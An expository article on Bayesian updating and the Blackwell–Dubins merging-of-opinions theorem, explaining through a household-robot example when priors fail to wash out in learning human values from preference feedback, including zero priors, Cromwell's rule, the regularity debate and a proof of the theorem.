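# Merging of opinions, and when priors fail to wash out in learning human values

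## Priors, feedback and what it means to learn values

Bayesian inference is a method for revising beliefs using evidence. A learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis under consideration, and updates those probabilities by a fixed rule after every observation. The prior is partly arbitrary, but the usual reassurance is that priors "wash out", meaning that two learners who start far apart and see the same evidence should end up close together. One precise version of this idea is called "merging of opinions", after a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 about when learners come to agree on what they will observe next.

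Whether the prior washes out matters a good deal when a system is learning what people value. Nobody can write those values down in full, so many AI systems estimate them from people's choices, comparisons and corrections, a process called value inference here. If the prior washes out, the estimate will reflect the people the system learned from. Otherwise it will remain a mixture of their values and somebody's starting guess, and the mixture can be permanent even if the system predicts people's feedback as well as possible.

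### Bayes' rule

Write $H$ for a hypothesis and $E$ for a piece of evidence. Bayes' rule is

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(E)}$$

Here $P(H)$ is the prior, the belief before the data. $P(E \mid H)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. $P(H \mid E)$ is the posterior, the belief after the data. The denominator $P(E)$ is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses, and it makes the posterior probabilities sum to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) describes the new probability as the old one times the hypothesis's predictive power.

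The odds form is often handier. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a household robot that tidies a flat is unsure whether its owner cares how fast it works. An owner who cares would pick the faster of two otherwise identical runs 90% of the time, and an owner who doesn't care would pick it half the time. The robot's prior probability that its owner cares is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. The owner picks the faster run. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.45 and the probability from 0.2 to about 0.31.

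If a second robot starts with a prior of 0.8 and the owner picks the faster run ten times in a row, the two robots finish at about 0.989 and 0.999. The second robot's odds are still sixteen times the first's, as they were at the start, because the same likelihood ratios multiplied both. But when both odds are very large, a factor of sixteen makes almost no difference to the probabilities. Washing out therefore means that the evidence swamps the prior without erasing it, and it depends on a supply of evidence whose likelihood ratio differs from one.

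Evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses does not change their relative odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats this as the essence of updating. Someone who is twice as confident in one possibility as in another, and then learns something true in both, should stay twice as confident.

### Values as the unknown

Value inference puts a reward function in the place of $H$. A reward function is a numerical representation of how good each outcome or action is, and here it stands for what a person values. The learner doesn't know the person's reward function $r$, so it has a prior $p(r)$ over the candidates. It also needs a feedback model $p(D \mid r)$, an assumed rule by which a person with reward function $r$ would produce the feedback $D$. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

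$$p(r \mid D) \propto p(D \mid r)\,p(r)$$

The feedback model deserves some suspicion, because two learners can disagree about it as well as about their priors. Scientists often design an experiment so that everyone can agree on the likelihoods, and then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, any remaining dispute about the result comes from the priors. This is rarely possible in value inference, where the likelihoods come from an assumption about how people turn values into choices.

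For comparisons the usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. If a person compares options $x$ and $y$, then

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The log-odds of preferring $x$ equal the difference in reward. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of preferring $x$, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2.2 gives 90%. Only differences affect the predictions, so adding ten to every reward would change none of them. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) uses the standard solution of requiring the scores to sum to zero before estimating them.

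Much of current AI training uses the same formula. Developers typically fit reward models (neural networks that score outputs) by maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood of a set of human preferences, as *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes. The formula is more a convenience than a theory of how the mind works. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, treats it as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, without implying that human values really are single numbers.

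Behaviour can also serve as feedback. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it on demonstrations of someone's behaviour. Its feedback model assumes that actions with higher long-run value are exponentially more probable. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced the method in 2007 for small problems. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks to approximate the posterior on larger problems, including learning Atari games from raw pixels.

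The prior's contribution is easy to see in a recent system for personalising generative models. The method in *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a library of expert models, each tuned to one measure of quality; for summarising radiology reports there are 29. A user picks between pairs of outputs, and Bayesian inference with a Bradley–Terry likelihood turns the picks into a posterior over how much the user cares about each measure. The method then blends the experts in proportions set by the average of that posterior. The prior gives every measure the same expected weight, so a user who has made no choices gets an equal blend, determined by the prior alone.

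Feedback then improves the blend. After each simulated user had made 100 choices, those users preferred the personalised radiology summaries to the equal blend's in 91.7% of the comparisons that had a winner, and the personalised short stories in 64.3%. But Shen and colleagues also note that the remaining uncertainty depends on which differences in quality the compared outputs happened to display, as well as on the number of comparisons.

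### A robot, its owner and the neighbours

The tidying robot makes the same point with only two weights. Suppose the owner's reward for a tidying run $x$ is

$$r(x) = w_1\,s(x) + w_2\,q(x)$$

where $s(x)$ measures how fast the run is and $q(x)$ measures how much disturbance it spares the neighbours. The robot knows how to measure both. What it has to learn is the weights: $w_1$, how much the owner cares about speed, and $w_2$, how much the owner cares about not disturbing the people next door.

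The robot shows the owner pairs of runs and asks which is better. As it happens, every pair differs only in speed. Perhaps the manufacturer recorded all the runs with the same vacuum cleaner at the same hour. Under the Bradley–Terry model the probability that the owner prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$\sigma\big(w_1[s(x) - s(y)] + w_2[q(x) - q(y)]\big)$$

and the second bracket is zero in every pair. The weight $w_2$ drops out, so the likelihood is flat in it. The robot can learn $w_1$ as precisely as anyone likes. Its belief about $w_2$ after a million comparisons is the belief it left the factory with, provided that its prior treats the two weights as independent (assume so for now).

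Robotics has a close counterpart to this toy example. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study robot arms that learn weights like these for jobs such as carrying a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. People who teach by demonstration can't attend to everything at once, so their demonstrations may show clearly how far to stay from the laptop but give poor guidance on how far to stay from the person. The robot then asks the person to compare pairs of trajectories and tells them which neglected features to concentrate on. The feedback model assumes that the person ignores all other features, so under that model, comparing two trajectories that agree on the neglected features yields no information.

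In one of their simulations, where the demonstrations had neglected a single feature, focused questions about that feature improved the robot's choices at first, but its choices got worse as more answers came in. The answers gave the robot precise information about the neglected feature but none about how to balance it against the others. Because the method caps the overall size of the weights, the growing weight on the neglected feature shrank the weights that the robot had already learned well. In the user study, some of the twelve participants also found this balance unclear, including one who was unsure how far to prioritise the named feature over the rest.

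### Predicting feedback and knowing values

People often confuse two questions about learners with different priors: whether they come to agree about the next piece of feedback, and whether they come to agree about the values behind it. The tidying robot example shows why these questions should be kept separate.

Suppose robots A and B both watch the owner answer thousands of speed-only comparisons. Both conclude that $w_1$ is about 2.2, so they make the same predictions about such comparisons. For example, both predict that the owner will pick the faster of two runs, one unit of speed apart, 90% of the time. But robot A began with a 10% probability that $w_2$ is 3 and a 90% probability that it is 0, while robot B began with the reverse, and both still hold those probabilities after the comparisons.

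Both robots then predict the owner's preference between a pair of runs that the owner has never seen. One run is one unit faster than the other, but it is noisier and so one unit worse for the neighbours. Robot A gives an 84% chance that the owner prefers the fast, noisy run, and Robot B gives 37%. If the robots chose by expected reward, A would take the noisy run and B the quiet one.

The robots' agreement about the next feedback covers only the comparisons in their stream, and no pair in that stream differs in noise. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem concerns this kind of agreement, about future observations from the process the learners are watching. A and B can therefore agree perfectly in this sense and still disagree forever about the neighbours.

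The literature on preference learning contains claims of both kinds, so it helps to check which kind a given sentence makes. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* says that a fitted Bradley–Terry model converges, with enough data, to the true preference distribution. This is a claim about choices, and it would be true of A and B. *UBP2* (2026), on training agents from preferences, explicitly aims to learn a proxy in the same equivalence class as the true reward, meaning the set of reward functions that would produce exactly the same preferences.

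Settling for a proxy often causes no problem. If every reward function in the class ranks the available actions the same way, it makes no difference which one the learner ends up with, which is why adding ten to every reward is harmless. A proxy becomes a problem when a later decision depends on something that differs between reward functions in the class. If the feedback compares only speed, a reward function that ignores the neighbours and one that puts them first belong to the same class, but they rank a late-evening vacuuming session very differently.

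Economists face this problem when they infer what people want from what they do. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour without any prior restrictions on rewards identifies only a set of observationally equivalent reward functions. To choose one, the analyst has to add an assumption, which then acts as a prior. Because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well even in the limit of many demonstrations, Bajgar and colleagues argue for computing a whole posterior instead of one best guess. A posterior includes all of these alternatives, but it doesn't choose between them, and their relative weights still come from the prior.

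Agreement about underlying quantities is also the more fragile of the two kinds. Earlier results showed that people's beliefs about a parameter merge after infinitely many signals if everyone knows how the signals depend on the parameter. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed that this agreement can fail when people are even slightly unsure about that dependence. This is a concern for value inference because the feedback model is itself an assumption about how feedback depends on values.

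The robot's first guess about the neighbours could survive in three ways. Its prior might have given the true value of $w_2$ a probability of zero, for example because the manufacturer fixed $w_2$ at zero. The feedback might carry no information about $w_2$, as in the speed-only comparisons. Or it might carry too little, because the runs differ so little in noise that the prior would take longer to wash out than the robot will be in service. More feedback of the same sort would eventually help only in the third case.

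## Zero priors and Cromwell's rule

If the manufacturer of the tidying robot fixes $w_2$ at zero, the robot will never learn that its owner cares about the neighbours, however often the owner picks the quieter run. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a rule against priors like this one in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980). He suggested that when a quantity can take only finitely many values, a reasonable person should give none of them probability zero. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland in August 1650 and begged its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

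Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes Lindley's best-known illustration, which comes from a later book. He told his readers to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese". One in a million is enough, but a reader who assigned the idea zero probability would remain unconvinced even if an army of astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

The rule doesn't apply to logic. Someone who has calculated the millionth digit of π can safely give the other nine digits probability zero.

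### Why zero and one never move

The proof takes one line. If $P(H) = 0$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0 \times P(E \mid H)}{P(E)} = 0$$

for any evidence $E$ that the learner thought possible. This posterior is the prior for the next observation, so the probability stays at zero for ever. A prior of one is just as rigid, because it gives the negation of $H$ a prior of zero, and the negation can't recover either.

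The proof does not cover the case where the learner observes something to which it gave probability zero. Then $P(E) = 0$, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined. That would at least alert somebody to a problem, but a learner that uses the Bradley–Terry model with finite rewards never encounters this case, because the model gives every possible answer some positive probability. A robot that is certain that $w_2 = 0$ can watch its owner choose the quiet run a thousand times in a row without observing anything to which it gave probability zero.

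Lindley also had disagreements between people in mind. If one scientist is certain that a hypothesis is false and another thinks it might be true, no experiment can settle the question between them. If both give it some probability, they will eventually agree, given suitable data.

### One in a million is not zero

Evidence can overcome a very small prior, but not a prior of zero. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of one in a million, and each observation is twice as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Each observation then doubles the odds. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, the hypothesis reaches even odds after about 20 observations, and after 10 more the odds are about a thousand to one in its favor. Starting at one in a billion would delay this by only 10 observations.

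In general the likelihood ratio varies from one observation to the next, so it is easier to work with logarithms, which turn the repeated multiplication into addition. If $H$ is true and has a single rival $H'$, the number of observations needed to reach even odds is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\log\big(P(H')/P(H)\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(P(E \mid H)/P(E \mid H')\big)\big]}$$

The numerator is the log of the prior odds against $H$. The denominator is the expected log likelihood ratio per observation, assuming $H$ is true.

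In the earlier example of an owner who may or may not care about speed, a fast pick multiplies the odds that the owner cares by 1.8. A slow pick, which an owner who cares makes 10% of the time, multiplies them by 0.2. The expected gain is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$ per comparison. With a prior of one in a million, the numerator is about 13.8, so the robot needs about 38 comparisons, though an unusual run of answers could change that number somewhat.

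The wait depends on the logarithm of the prior, so lowering the prior from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles it. A prior of exactly zero makes the numerator, and therefore the wait, infinite. The wait can also become very long when the feedback barely distinguishes the two hypotheses, because the denominator is then close to zero, and Cromwell's rule does not prevent this.

### Weights on a continuum

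The rule as stated covers finitely many possibilities, but $w_2$ could be any real number, and no prior can give every real number a positive probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counting argument for this. At most two values can have probability of at least 1/2, and in general at most $n$ can have probability of at least $1/n$, since otherwise the total would exceed one. Every positive probability is at least $1/n$ for some $n$, so we can list all the values with positive probability by going through $n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, and there are at most countably many of them. The real numbers are uncountable, so nearly all of them must get probability zero.

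The usual replacement is to require positive probability for every neighbourhood, meaning every interval around a value, however narrow. Lindley put it as a density that nowhere vanishes, or alternatively as no open set with probability zero. If the robot's prior for $w_2$ is a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, the exact value 3 has probability zero, but the interval from 2.9 to 3.1 has a probability of about 0.0009. Informative comparisons can build on that. A prior spread evenly between 0 and 2 gives the same interval nothing, and the robot can never conclude that $w_2$ is near 3. (Absolute continuity, the condition in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, is the general form of the rule: the learner may give probability zero only to events that have probability zero under the true distribution too.)

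### The dispute over regularity

Many philosophers want a stricter condition than positive probability for neighbourhoods. They want "regularity", the principle that a rational person gives probability zero only to what she regards as impossible. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms defended it in 1980, and *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran, 2014) sets out their arguments before rejecting them. One argument, the green-cheese point, is that someone who starts at zero would refuse to believe a proposition whatever the evidence. Another is that if your credence (degree of belief) in a proposition is zero, you should think it fair to give away a ticket that pays a dollar if the proposition is true, even though you might lose a dollar that way and can't gain one.

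Lewis and Skyrms used infinitesimals, positive numbers smaller than every positive real number, to keep regularity on a continuum. A dart's chance of landing exactly on the centre line of a board would then be infinitesimal instead of zero.

Easwaran replies that an event with probability zero need not be impossible. A full description of someone's beliefs includes the set of possibilities she recognises as well as her numerical credences, so the dart's landing on the line can have probability zero and still be in the set. Giving away the free ticket has an expected value of zero, but the set includes the possibility of a loss, which can break the tie in favour of keeping the ticket.

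Easwaran also shows that replacing a zero prior with an infinitesimal one doesn't let ordinary evidence make a hypothesis credible. If $A$ has an infinitesimal probability and the evidence $B$ has an ordinary positive one, then $P(A \mid B)$ is at most $P(A)/P(B)$, which is still infinitesimal. Only evidence that was itself infinitesimally probable could make $A$ credible. Infinitesimals therefore don't seem to solve the problem for value inference. After any number of ordinary comparisons, a robot with an infinitesimal prior on $w_2$ being near 3 would be no closer to believing it than a robot with a prior of zero. The robot needs to give values near 3 an ordinary positive probability, which both sides of the dispute can accept.

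The most discussed objection to infinitesimals is Timothy Williamson's, from 2007. It uses two fair coins, each tossed once a second forever, with the second coin starting one second after the first. The first coin has some probability $p$ of always landing heads. The second coin differs only in its starting time, so it has the same probability. From its second toss onwards, the first coin is tossed at the same times as the second coin, so those tosses should also have probability $p$ of all landing heads. The probability that the first coin lands heads on its first toss and on all the later ones is therefore $p/2$. So $p = p/2$, and $p$ must be zero even if infinitesimals are allowed.

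Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, replies that Williamson's argument is mistaken. In his corrected version, regularity survives but a basic property of shifts fails, roughly the assumption that moving an endless series of independent tosses along by one place doesn't change its probability. Parker, in *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability*, sides with Williamson and argues that Howson's objection fails. Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers have built a theory of probability that keeps regularity by using infinitesimals.

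Alan Hájek objects to regularity on decision-theoretic grounds. Some coherent hypotheses imply that we face gambles with infinite expected value, and regularity requires giving each of these hypotheses some positive probability. According to Greco's summary in *Humility and Complexity* (2025), every option then has infinite or undefined expected utility, so expected utility can't guide a choice between them. Greco's own objection, which doesn't depend on infinities, is that keeping every coherent hypothesis under consideration requires an enormous space of possibilities, and no reasoner with limited computing power, whether a person or a robot, can update beliefs over such a space.

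Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, takes an intermediate position, arguing that in the cases that come up in science, one can choose an ordinary real-valued probability measure that preserves "enough" regularity. The debate remains unsettled. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, shows that four individually plausible claims about credences and comparative confidence, including the claim that rational credences are real numbers, can't all be true.

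### How zeros enter value inference

Zero priors usually come from the choice of model, since few designers would deliberately tell a robot that some human value is impossible. Lindley illustrates this with a coin. Someone who models the coin as fair, with independent tosses, will still give heads a probability of 1/2 after a hundred tails in a row. Treating the coin's bias as unknown fixes that. But if heads and tails alternate, the improved model still predicts about 1/2 each time, since half the tosses so far were heads. A model in which each toss depends on the previous one handles alternation but fails on a repeating pattern of three, and so on. Each model implicitly gives probability zero to nearly everything the next one allows.

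A Bayesian will find it hard to notice such a zero in her own prior. Lindley cites Philip Dawid's result that every Bayesian is certain of being well calibrated in the long run, meaning that events to which she gives a probability of 70% will happen 70% of the time. But that certainty is based on her own probabilities. The person who believes the coin is fair expects to be calibrated because she considers a long string of tails so improbable.

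The standard reward function in robotics is a weighted sum of features from a fixed list. A prior can have positive density over all possible weights and still give probability zero to any value that depends on something outside the list. Greco uses a game of poker to argue that leaving a possibility out of a model amounts to ruling it out. A player considers the 52 standard cards and ignores the possibility that an opponent holds an "earl of quills". The axioms of probability give the player's whole set of possibilities a probability of one, so everything outside it gets zero collectively, even if the player never assigns zero to each outside possibility. In the same way, a robot with no feature for noise is mathematically the same as a robot with the noise weight $w_2$ fixed at zero.

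Suppose the owner's true weights are $w_1 = 2.2$ on speed and $w_2 = 3$ on the neighbours. In half the comparisons, one run is a unit faster and otherwise identical, and the owner picks it 90% of the time. In the other half, the faster run is also a unit worse for the neighbours, and the owner picks it only 31% of the time. A robot with $w_2$ fixed at zero can't distinguish the two kinds of comparison, since each offers one extra unit of speed. It settles on a $w_1$ of roughly 0.43, which matches the overall rate of about 61%, and so it predicts 61% for both kinds and is wrong about both. It would have learned the right value of $w_1$ from speed-only comparisons, but here it can only interpret the owner's concern for the neighbours as a weaker preference for speed.

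By contrast, suppose a robot knows $w_1$ and gives $w_2 = 3$ a prior of one in a million, with the rest of its probability on $w_2 = 0$. Each comparison of the second kind adds about 1.0 to the log likelihood ratio in expectation, so the robot reaches even odds after about 14 of them.

Real robots have the same problem. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Dragan and colleagues (2018) describe a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther away from her, but no objective in the robot's hypothesis space expresses that wish. The robot treats the push as evidence about the objectives it does have, and changes its behaviour in ways she didn't intend. Dragan and colleagues had the robot estimate how relevant each correction was to its hypothesis space and learn more cautiously from the less relevant ones, which reduced the unintended learning in a user study.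 *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that maintaining a probability distribution over objectives isn't enough to solve the problem, because such methods still estimate which hypothesis is correct without checking whether any of them is.

Other modelling choices have the same effect:

- **Sign constraints.** A designer might require $w_1 \geq 0$ on the grounds that nobody wants a slower robot. Then an owner with a nervous cat picks the faster run only 27% of the time, which corresponds to $w_1 = -1$. The robot's estimate gets stuck at the boundary, $w_1 = 0$, and it concludes that the owner is indifferent to speed.
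- **Bounds.** If the designer caps $w_2$ at 1 and plentiful speed-only comparisons hold $w_1$ at 2.2, the robot will never put the chance of the owner choosing the fast, noisy run below about 77%. The true figure is 31%. The cap on the overall size of the weights in the method that Merker, Walker and Bobu studied is a bound of this kind.
- **Hard rules.** A manufacturer might write "never vacuum after nine in the evening" into the reward function as a huge fixed penalty. If the owner drops a glass at ten and asks the robot to clean up, the robot can't treat the request as evidence that the penalty is wrong.

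A manufacturer may well want the robot to obey the last rule whatever it learns. The manufacturer can ensure this without a zero prior by restricting what the robot does after nine while leaving open what the owner wants.

An obvious repair is to reserve some probability, say 1%, for a catch-all hypothesis that the owner cares about something not on the list, but it is hard to work out what such a hypothesis predicts. Greco describes this problem for scientific theories. Unless we can say how often an owner with an unknown concern would pick the faster run, there is no likelihood, and so no way to update. Greco would rather have a reasoner who is ready to replace the model when it stops working, and Lindley similarly recommends using a simple model but abandoning it when unexpected data count against it.

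That advice could work in the mixed comparisons above. Anyone who sorted the owner's answers by noise would see rates of 90% and 31% where the robot predicted 61% for both, and could add the missing feature. If the comparisons differed only in speed, the answers would not reveal the problem, because a robot with $w_2$ fixed at zero would predict every answer as well as a robot whose prior allowed nonzero values.

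## The Blackwell–Dubins theorem on merging of opinions

Cromwell's rule concerns the possibilities a single learner keeps open. In 1962, Blackwell and Dubins asked whether two learners who keep the same possibilities open and watch the same stream of data will end up making the same forecasts, however different their priors were.

The question mattered to subjective Bayesians, who hold that a probability is one person's degree of belief and that reasonable people can start from different ones. Critics complained that this makes science a matter of opinion. The usual reply is that the priors wash out as evidence accumulates. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms became the standard foundation for subjective probability, had already proved a version of this claim for finitely many hypotheses and repeated independent observations.

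*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) proves the simplest case, with two hypotheses and two possible observations. The evidence eventually outweighs any priors other than zero and one, as with the two robots that watched the same ten choices.

Philosophers and statisticians have relied on such results ever since. In *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) extend Savage's results to defend the subjective view. In *Deceptive Credences*, Gong, Kadane and colleagues call this kind of convergence a familiar defence of that view, then examine how convergence can fail.

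The Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires neither a finite list of hypotheses nor independent observations. The paper grew out of Blackwell's earlier result about the digits of a random number between 0 and 1. If the number has a probability density, someone who has seen enough of its digits should regard the remaining ones as practically uniform, whatever the density. Each digit narrows the interval containing the number to a tenth of its previous length, and a smooth density is nearly flat over a small enough interval. So two people who start with different densities will come to agree about the remaining digits. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the general theorem as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data".

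### The statement

Suppose two learners observe the same infinite sequence $x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots$. Before any data arrive, the first assigns a probability $P(E)$ to every event $E$ about the whole sequence, and the second assigns $Q(E)$. In value inference, a prior over reward functions and a feedback model together determine $P$. The probability of a stretch of feedback is its likelihood averaged over the prior. After $n$ observations, each learner conditions on $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ to get a probability distribution over the rest of the sequence.

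The theorem measures the gap between those distributions by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

$$d_n = \sup_E \big|\,P(E \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(E \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\,\big|$$

Here $E$ ranges over all events about the future, however remote or complicated. The distance is 0 if the learners assign the same probability to every such event, and 1 if the two distributions are mutually singular, meaning that each learner is certain of an event to which the other gives probability zero. If one person is certain that a coin's chance of heads is 0.30 and another is certain that it is 0.75, they differ by 0.45 about the next toss but by 1 about the whole future, because they are certain of different long-run shares of heads.

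Merging means that $d_n$ converges to zero. The learners' probabilities then become close for all future events at once, however distant or elaborate.

The condition is absolute continuity. $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, written $Q \ll P$, if every event that $P$ gives probability zero also has probability zero under $Q$:

$$P(A) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; Q(A) = 0 \quad \text{for every event } A$$

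The theorem can now be stated exactly:

> If $Q \ll P$, then $d_n \to 0$ as $n \to \infty$, with $Q$-probability one.

Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, distinguish two readings of the theorem. If $P$ and $Q$ are two people's beliefs, the theorem is about consensus. If $Q$ is instead the process that generates the data and $P$ is somebody's belief about it, the theorem is about accuracy, because the believer's forecasts eventually match the true probabilities.

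Under the first reading, the phrase "with $Q$-probability one" makes the guarantee somewhat subjective. The second person is certain that their opinions will merge, but her certainty rests on her own probabilities. In the passage that Parmigiani reprints, Blackwell and Dubins likewise conclude that two individuals who agree only about which events have positive probability "are certain" that their opinions will become and remain close.

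To illustrate with Blackwell's digits, let $P$ be the uniform distribution and let $Q$ have density $2x$, which makes larger numbers more probable. Before anyone sees a digit, the distance between them is 0.25. It falls to about 0.019 if the first digit is 6, and to about 0.002 if the second is 3.

However much time passes, the learners' opinions will merge only if they see the data. Blackwell and Dubins warned about this with the example of a coin known to have one of two biases. Suppose the chance of heads is either 0.9 or 0.5, and one person thinks there is a 20% probability that it is 0.9, while another thinks there is an 80% probability. If they see no tosses, they will give the millionth toss a 58% and an 82% chance of heads, respectively, just as they do for the first.

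The theorem also has two technical assumptions. One is that conditional distributions for the future given the past exist, which Blackwell and Dubins considered mild because they knew of no natural probability without them. The other is countable additivity, which requires the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens to equal the sum of their probabilities. Savage's axioms don't require countable additivity, and Pomatto and colleagues show that without it two people can satisfy the axioms, start with compatible opinions and still disagree forever. The problem arises when an opinion is a mixture of two others that give the same probability to every finite history. No amount of data favours either component, so the mixture never moves towards either.

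### The proof

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online course in quantitative economics, proves the theorem by following a single number, the likelihood ratio:

$$Z_n = \frac{Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)}$$

It compares how well the two learners predicted the data so far. It starts at 1, and rises whenever the second learner gave the latest observation a higher probability than the first did. (The formula is for observations with finitely many possible values. In general $Z_n$ is a ratio of densities.)

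**Step 1. The ratio is a martingale.** Suppose the first learner gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss and the second gives it 0.8. Heads would multiply the ratio by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and tails would multiply it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The first learner considers these equally likely, so she expects a multiplier of exactly 1. Her expected multiplier is 1 whatever the two forecasts are. A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its present value, and it is the standard model of a fair game.

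**Step 2: the ratio settles at a positive number.** Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that never falls below zero converges to a finite limit with probability one. Roughly, if it kept swinging between 1 and 2 for ever, a gambler could expect unlimited profits by repeatedly buying at 1 and selling at 2, which is impossible in a fair game.

Absolute continuity identifies the limit. It guarantees that $Q$ has a density $Z$ with respect to $P$ on entire sequences, which means that $Q(A) = \mathbb{E}_P[Z\,\mathbf{1}_A]$ for every event $A$, where $\mathbf{1}_A$ is 1 if $A$ happens and 0 otherwise. $Z_n$ is then the first learner's expectation of $Z$ given the first $n$ observations, and it converges to $Z$. The limit is also positive as far as the second learner is concerned, because

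$$Q(Z = 0) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[Z\,\mathbf{1}_{\{Z=0\}}\big] = 0$$

If two learners kept making substantially different forecasts forever, new observations would keep changing the ratio by a substantial factor, so it couldn't settle at a finite positive number.

**Step 3: a formula for the distance.** The ratio for the whole sequence is $Z$, and the first $n$ observations account for $Z_n$ of it, so the ratio for the remaining observations is $Z/Z_n$. Total variation distance is half the average gap between that ratio and 1, where the first learner's conditional probabilities supply the average:

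$$d_n = \frac{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\,|Z - Z_n| \;\big|\; x_1,\dots,x_n\,\big]}{2\,Z_n}$$

The denominator converges to $2Z$, which is positive by step 2. It remains to show that the numerator goes to zero.

**Step 4: truncation.** It may seem that the numerator must vanish simply because $Z_n$ converges to $Z$. But the numerator is an average over all the continuations that the first learner considers possible, and a few very improbable continuations with an enormous $Z$ might hold the average up. The remedy is to cut $Z$ at some large number $M$. Let $U$ be the smaller of $Z$ and $M$, and let $V$ be the excess of $Z$ over $M$, if there is any. Then $Z = U + V$. Write $U_n$ and $V_n$ for the first learner's expectations of $U$ and $V$ after $n$ observations. By the triangle inequality,

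$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\,|Z - Z_n| \;\big|\; x_1,\dots,x_n\,\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_P\big[\,|U - U_n| \;\big|\; x_1,\dots,x_n\,\big] + 2V_n$$

The first term on the right goes to zero because $U$ never exceeds $M$, and so no rare continuation can contribute much. Let $W_m$ be the largest gap between $U$ and $U_k$ for any $k \ge m$. For $n > m$, the first term is at most the expectation of $W_m$ given the data. That expectation converges to $W_m$ as $n$ grows, and $W_m$ goes to zero as $m$ grows because $U_k$ converges to $U$.

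The second term converges to $2V$, so in the long run the numerator is at most twice the excess of $Z$ over $M$. This holds for every $M$. Since $Z$ is finite, we can choose an $M$ above $Z$, which makes the bound zero and completes the proof.

The 1962 paper instead finishes by showing that the distance is at most a small number $\varepsilon$ plus the second learner's probability that the remaining ratio $Z/Z_n$ exceeds $1 + \varepsilon$. With $Q$-probability one, that probability eventually stays below $\varepsilon$, and the distance is then at most $2\varepsilon$.

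### One-sided and mutual absolute continuity

Both the condition $Q \ll P$ and the guarantee are one-directional, as one of QuantEcon's exercises illustrates. A woman is sure that a coin favours tails, and she spreads her prior evenly over chances of heads between 0 and 1/2. A man spreads his evenly between 0 and 1. She rules out everything he rules out, so her distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to his. But he gives a probability of 1/2 to the coin favouring heads, and she gives that zero, so his distribution is not absolutely continuous with respect to hers.

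Her posterior is always the same as his would be if he were told that the coin favours tails, so the distance between their forecasts is exactly his current probability that it favours heads. That probability goes to zero if the coin favours tails, and their forecasts merge, but it goes to one if the coin favours heads. After ten heads in a row, the distance is already 0.9995.

So she is certain that their opinions will merge, and he thinks there is an even chance that they won't. Both are applying the theorem correctly. The robot whose designer insisted on $w_1 \ge 0$ is in the woman's position. It is certain that it will come to agree with any robot that has a broader prior, and it will be wrong about this if its owner prefers slow runs.

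For both people to be certain of merging, each distribution must be absolutely continuous with respect to the other, meaning that they assign probability zero to the same events. Savage pointed out that if the observations are independent draws given some parameter, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, one can compare the two priors on the parameter instead of checking every event about an infinite sequence. In the coin example, it is enough for both prior densities to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1.

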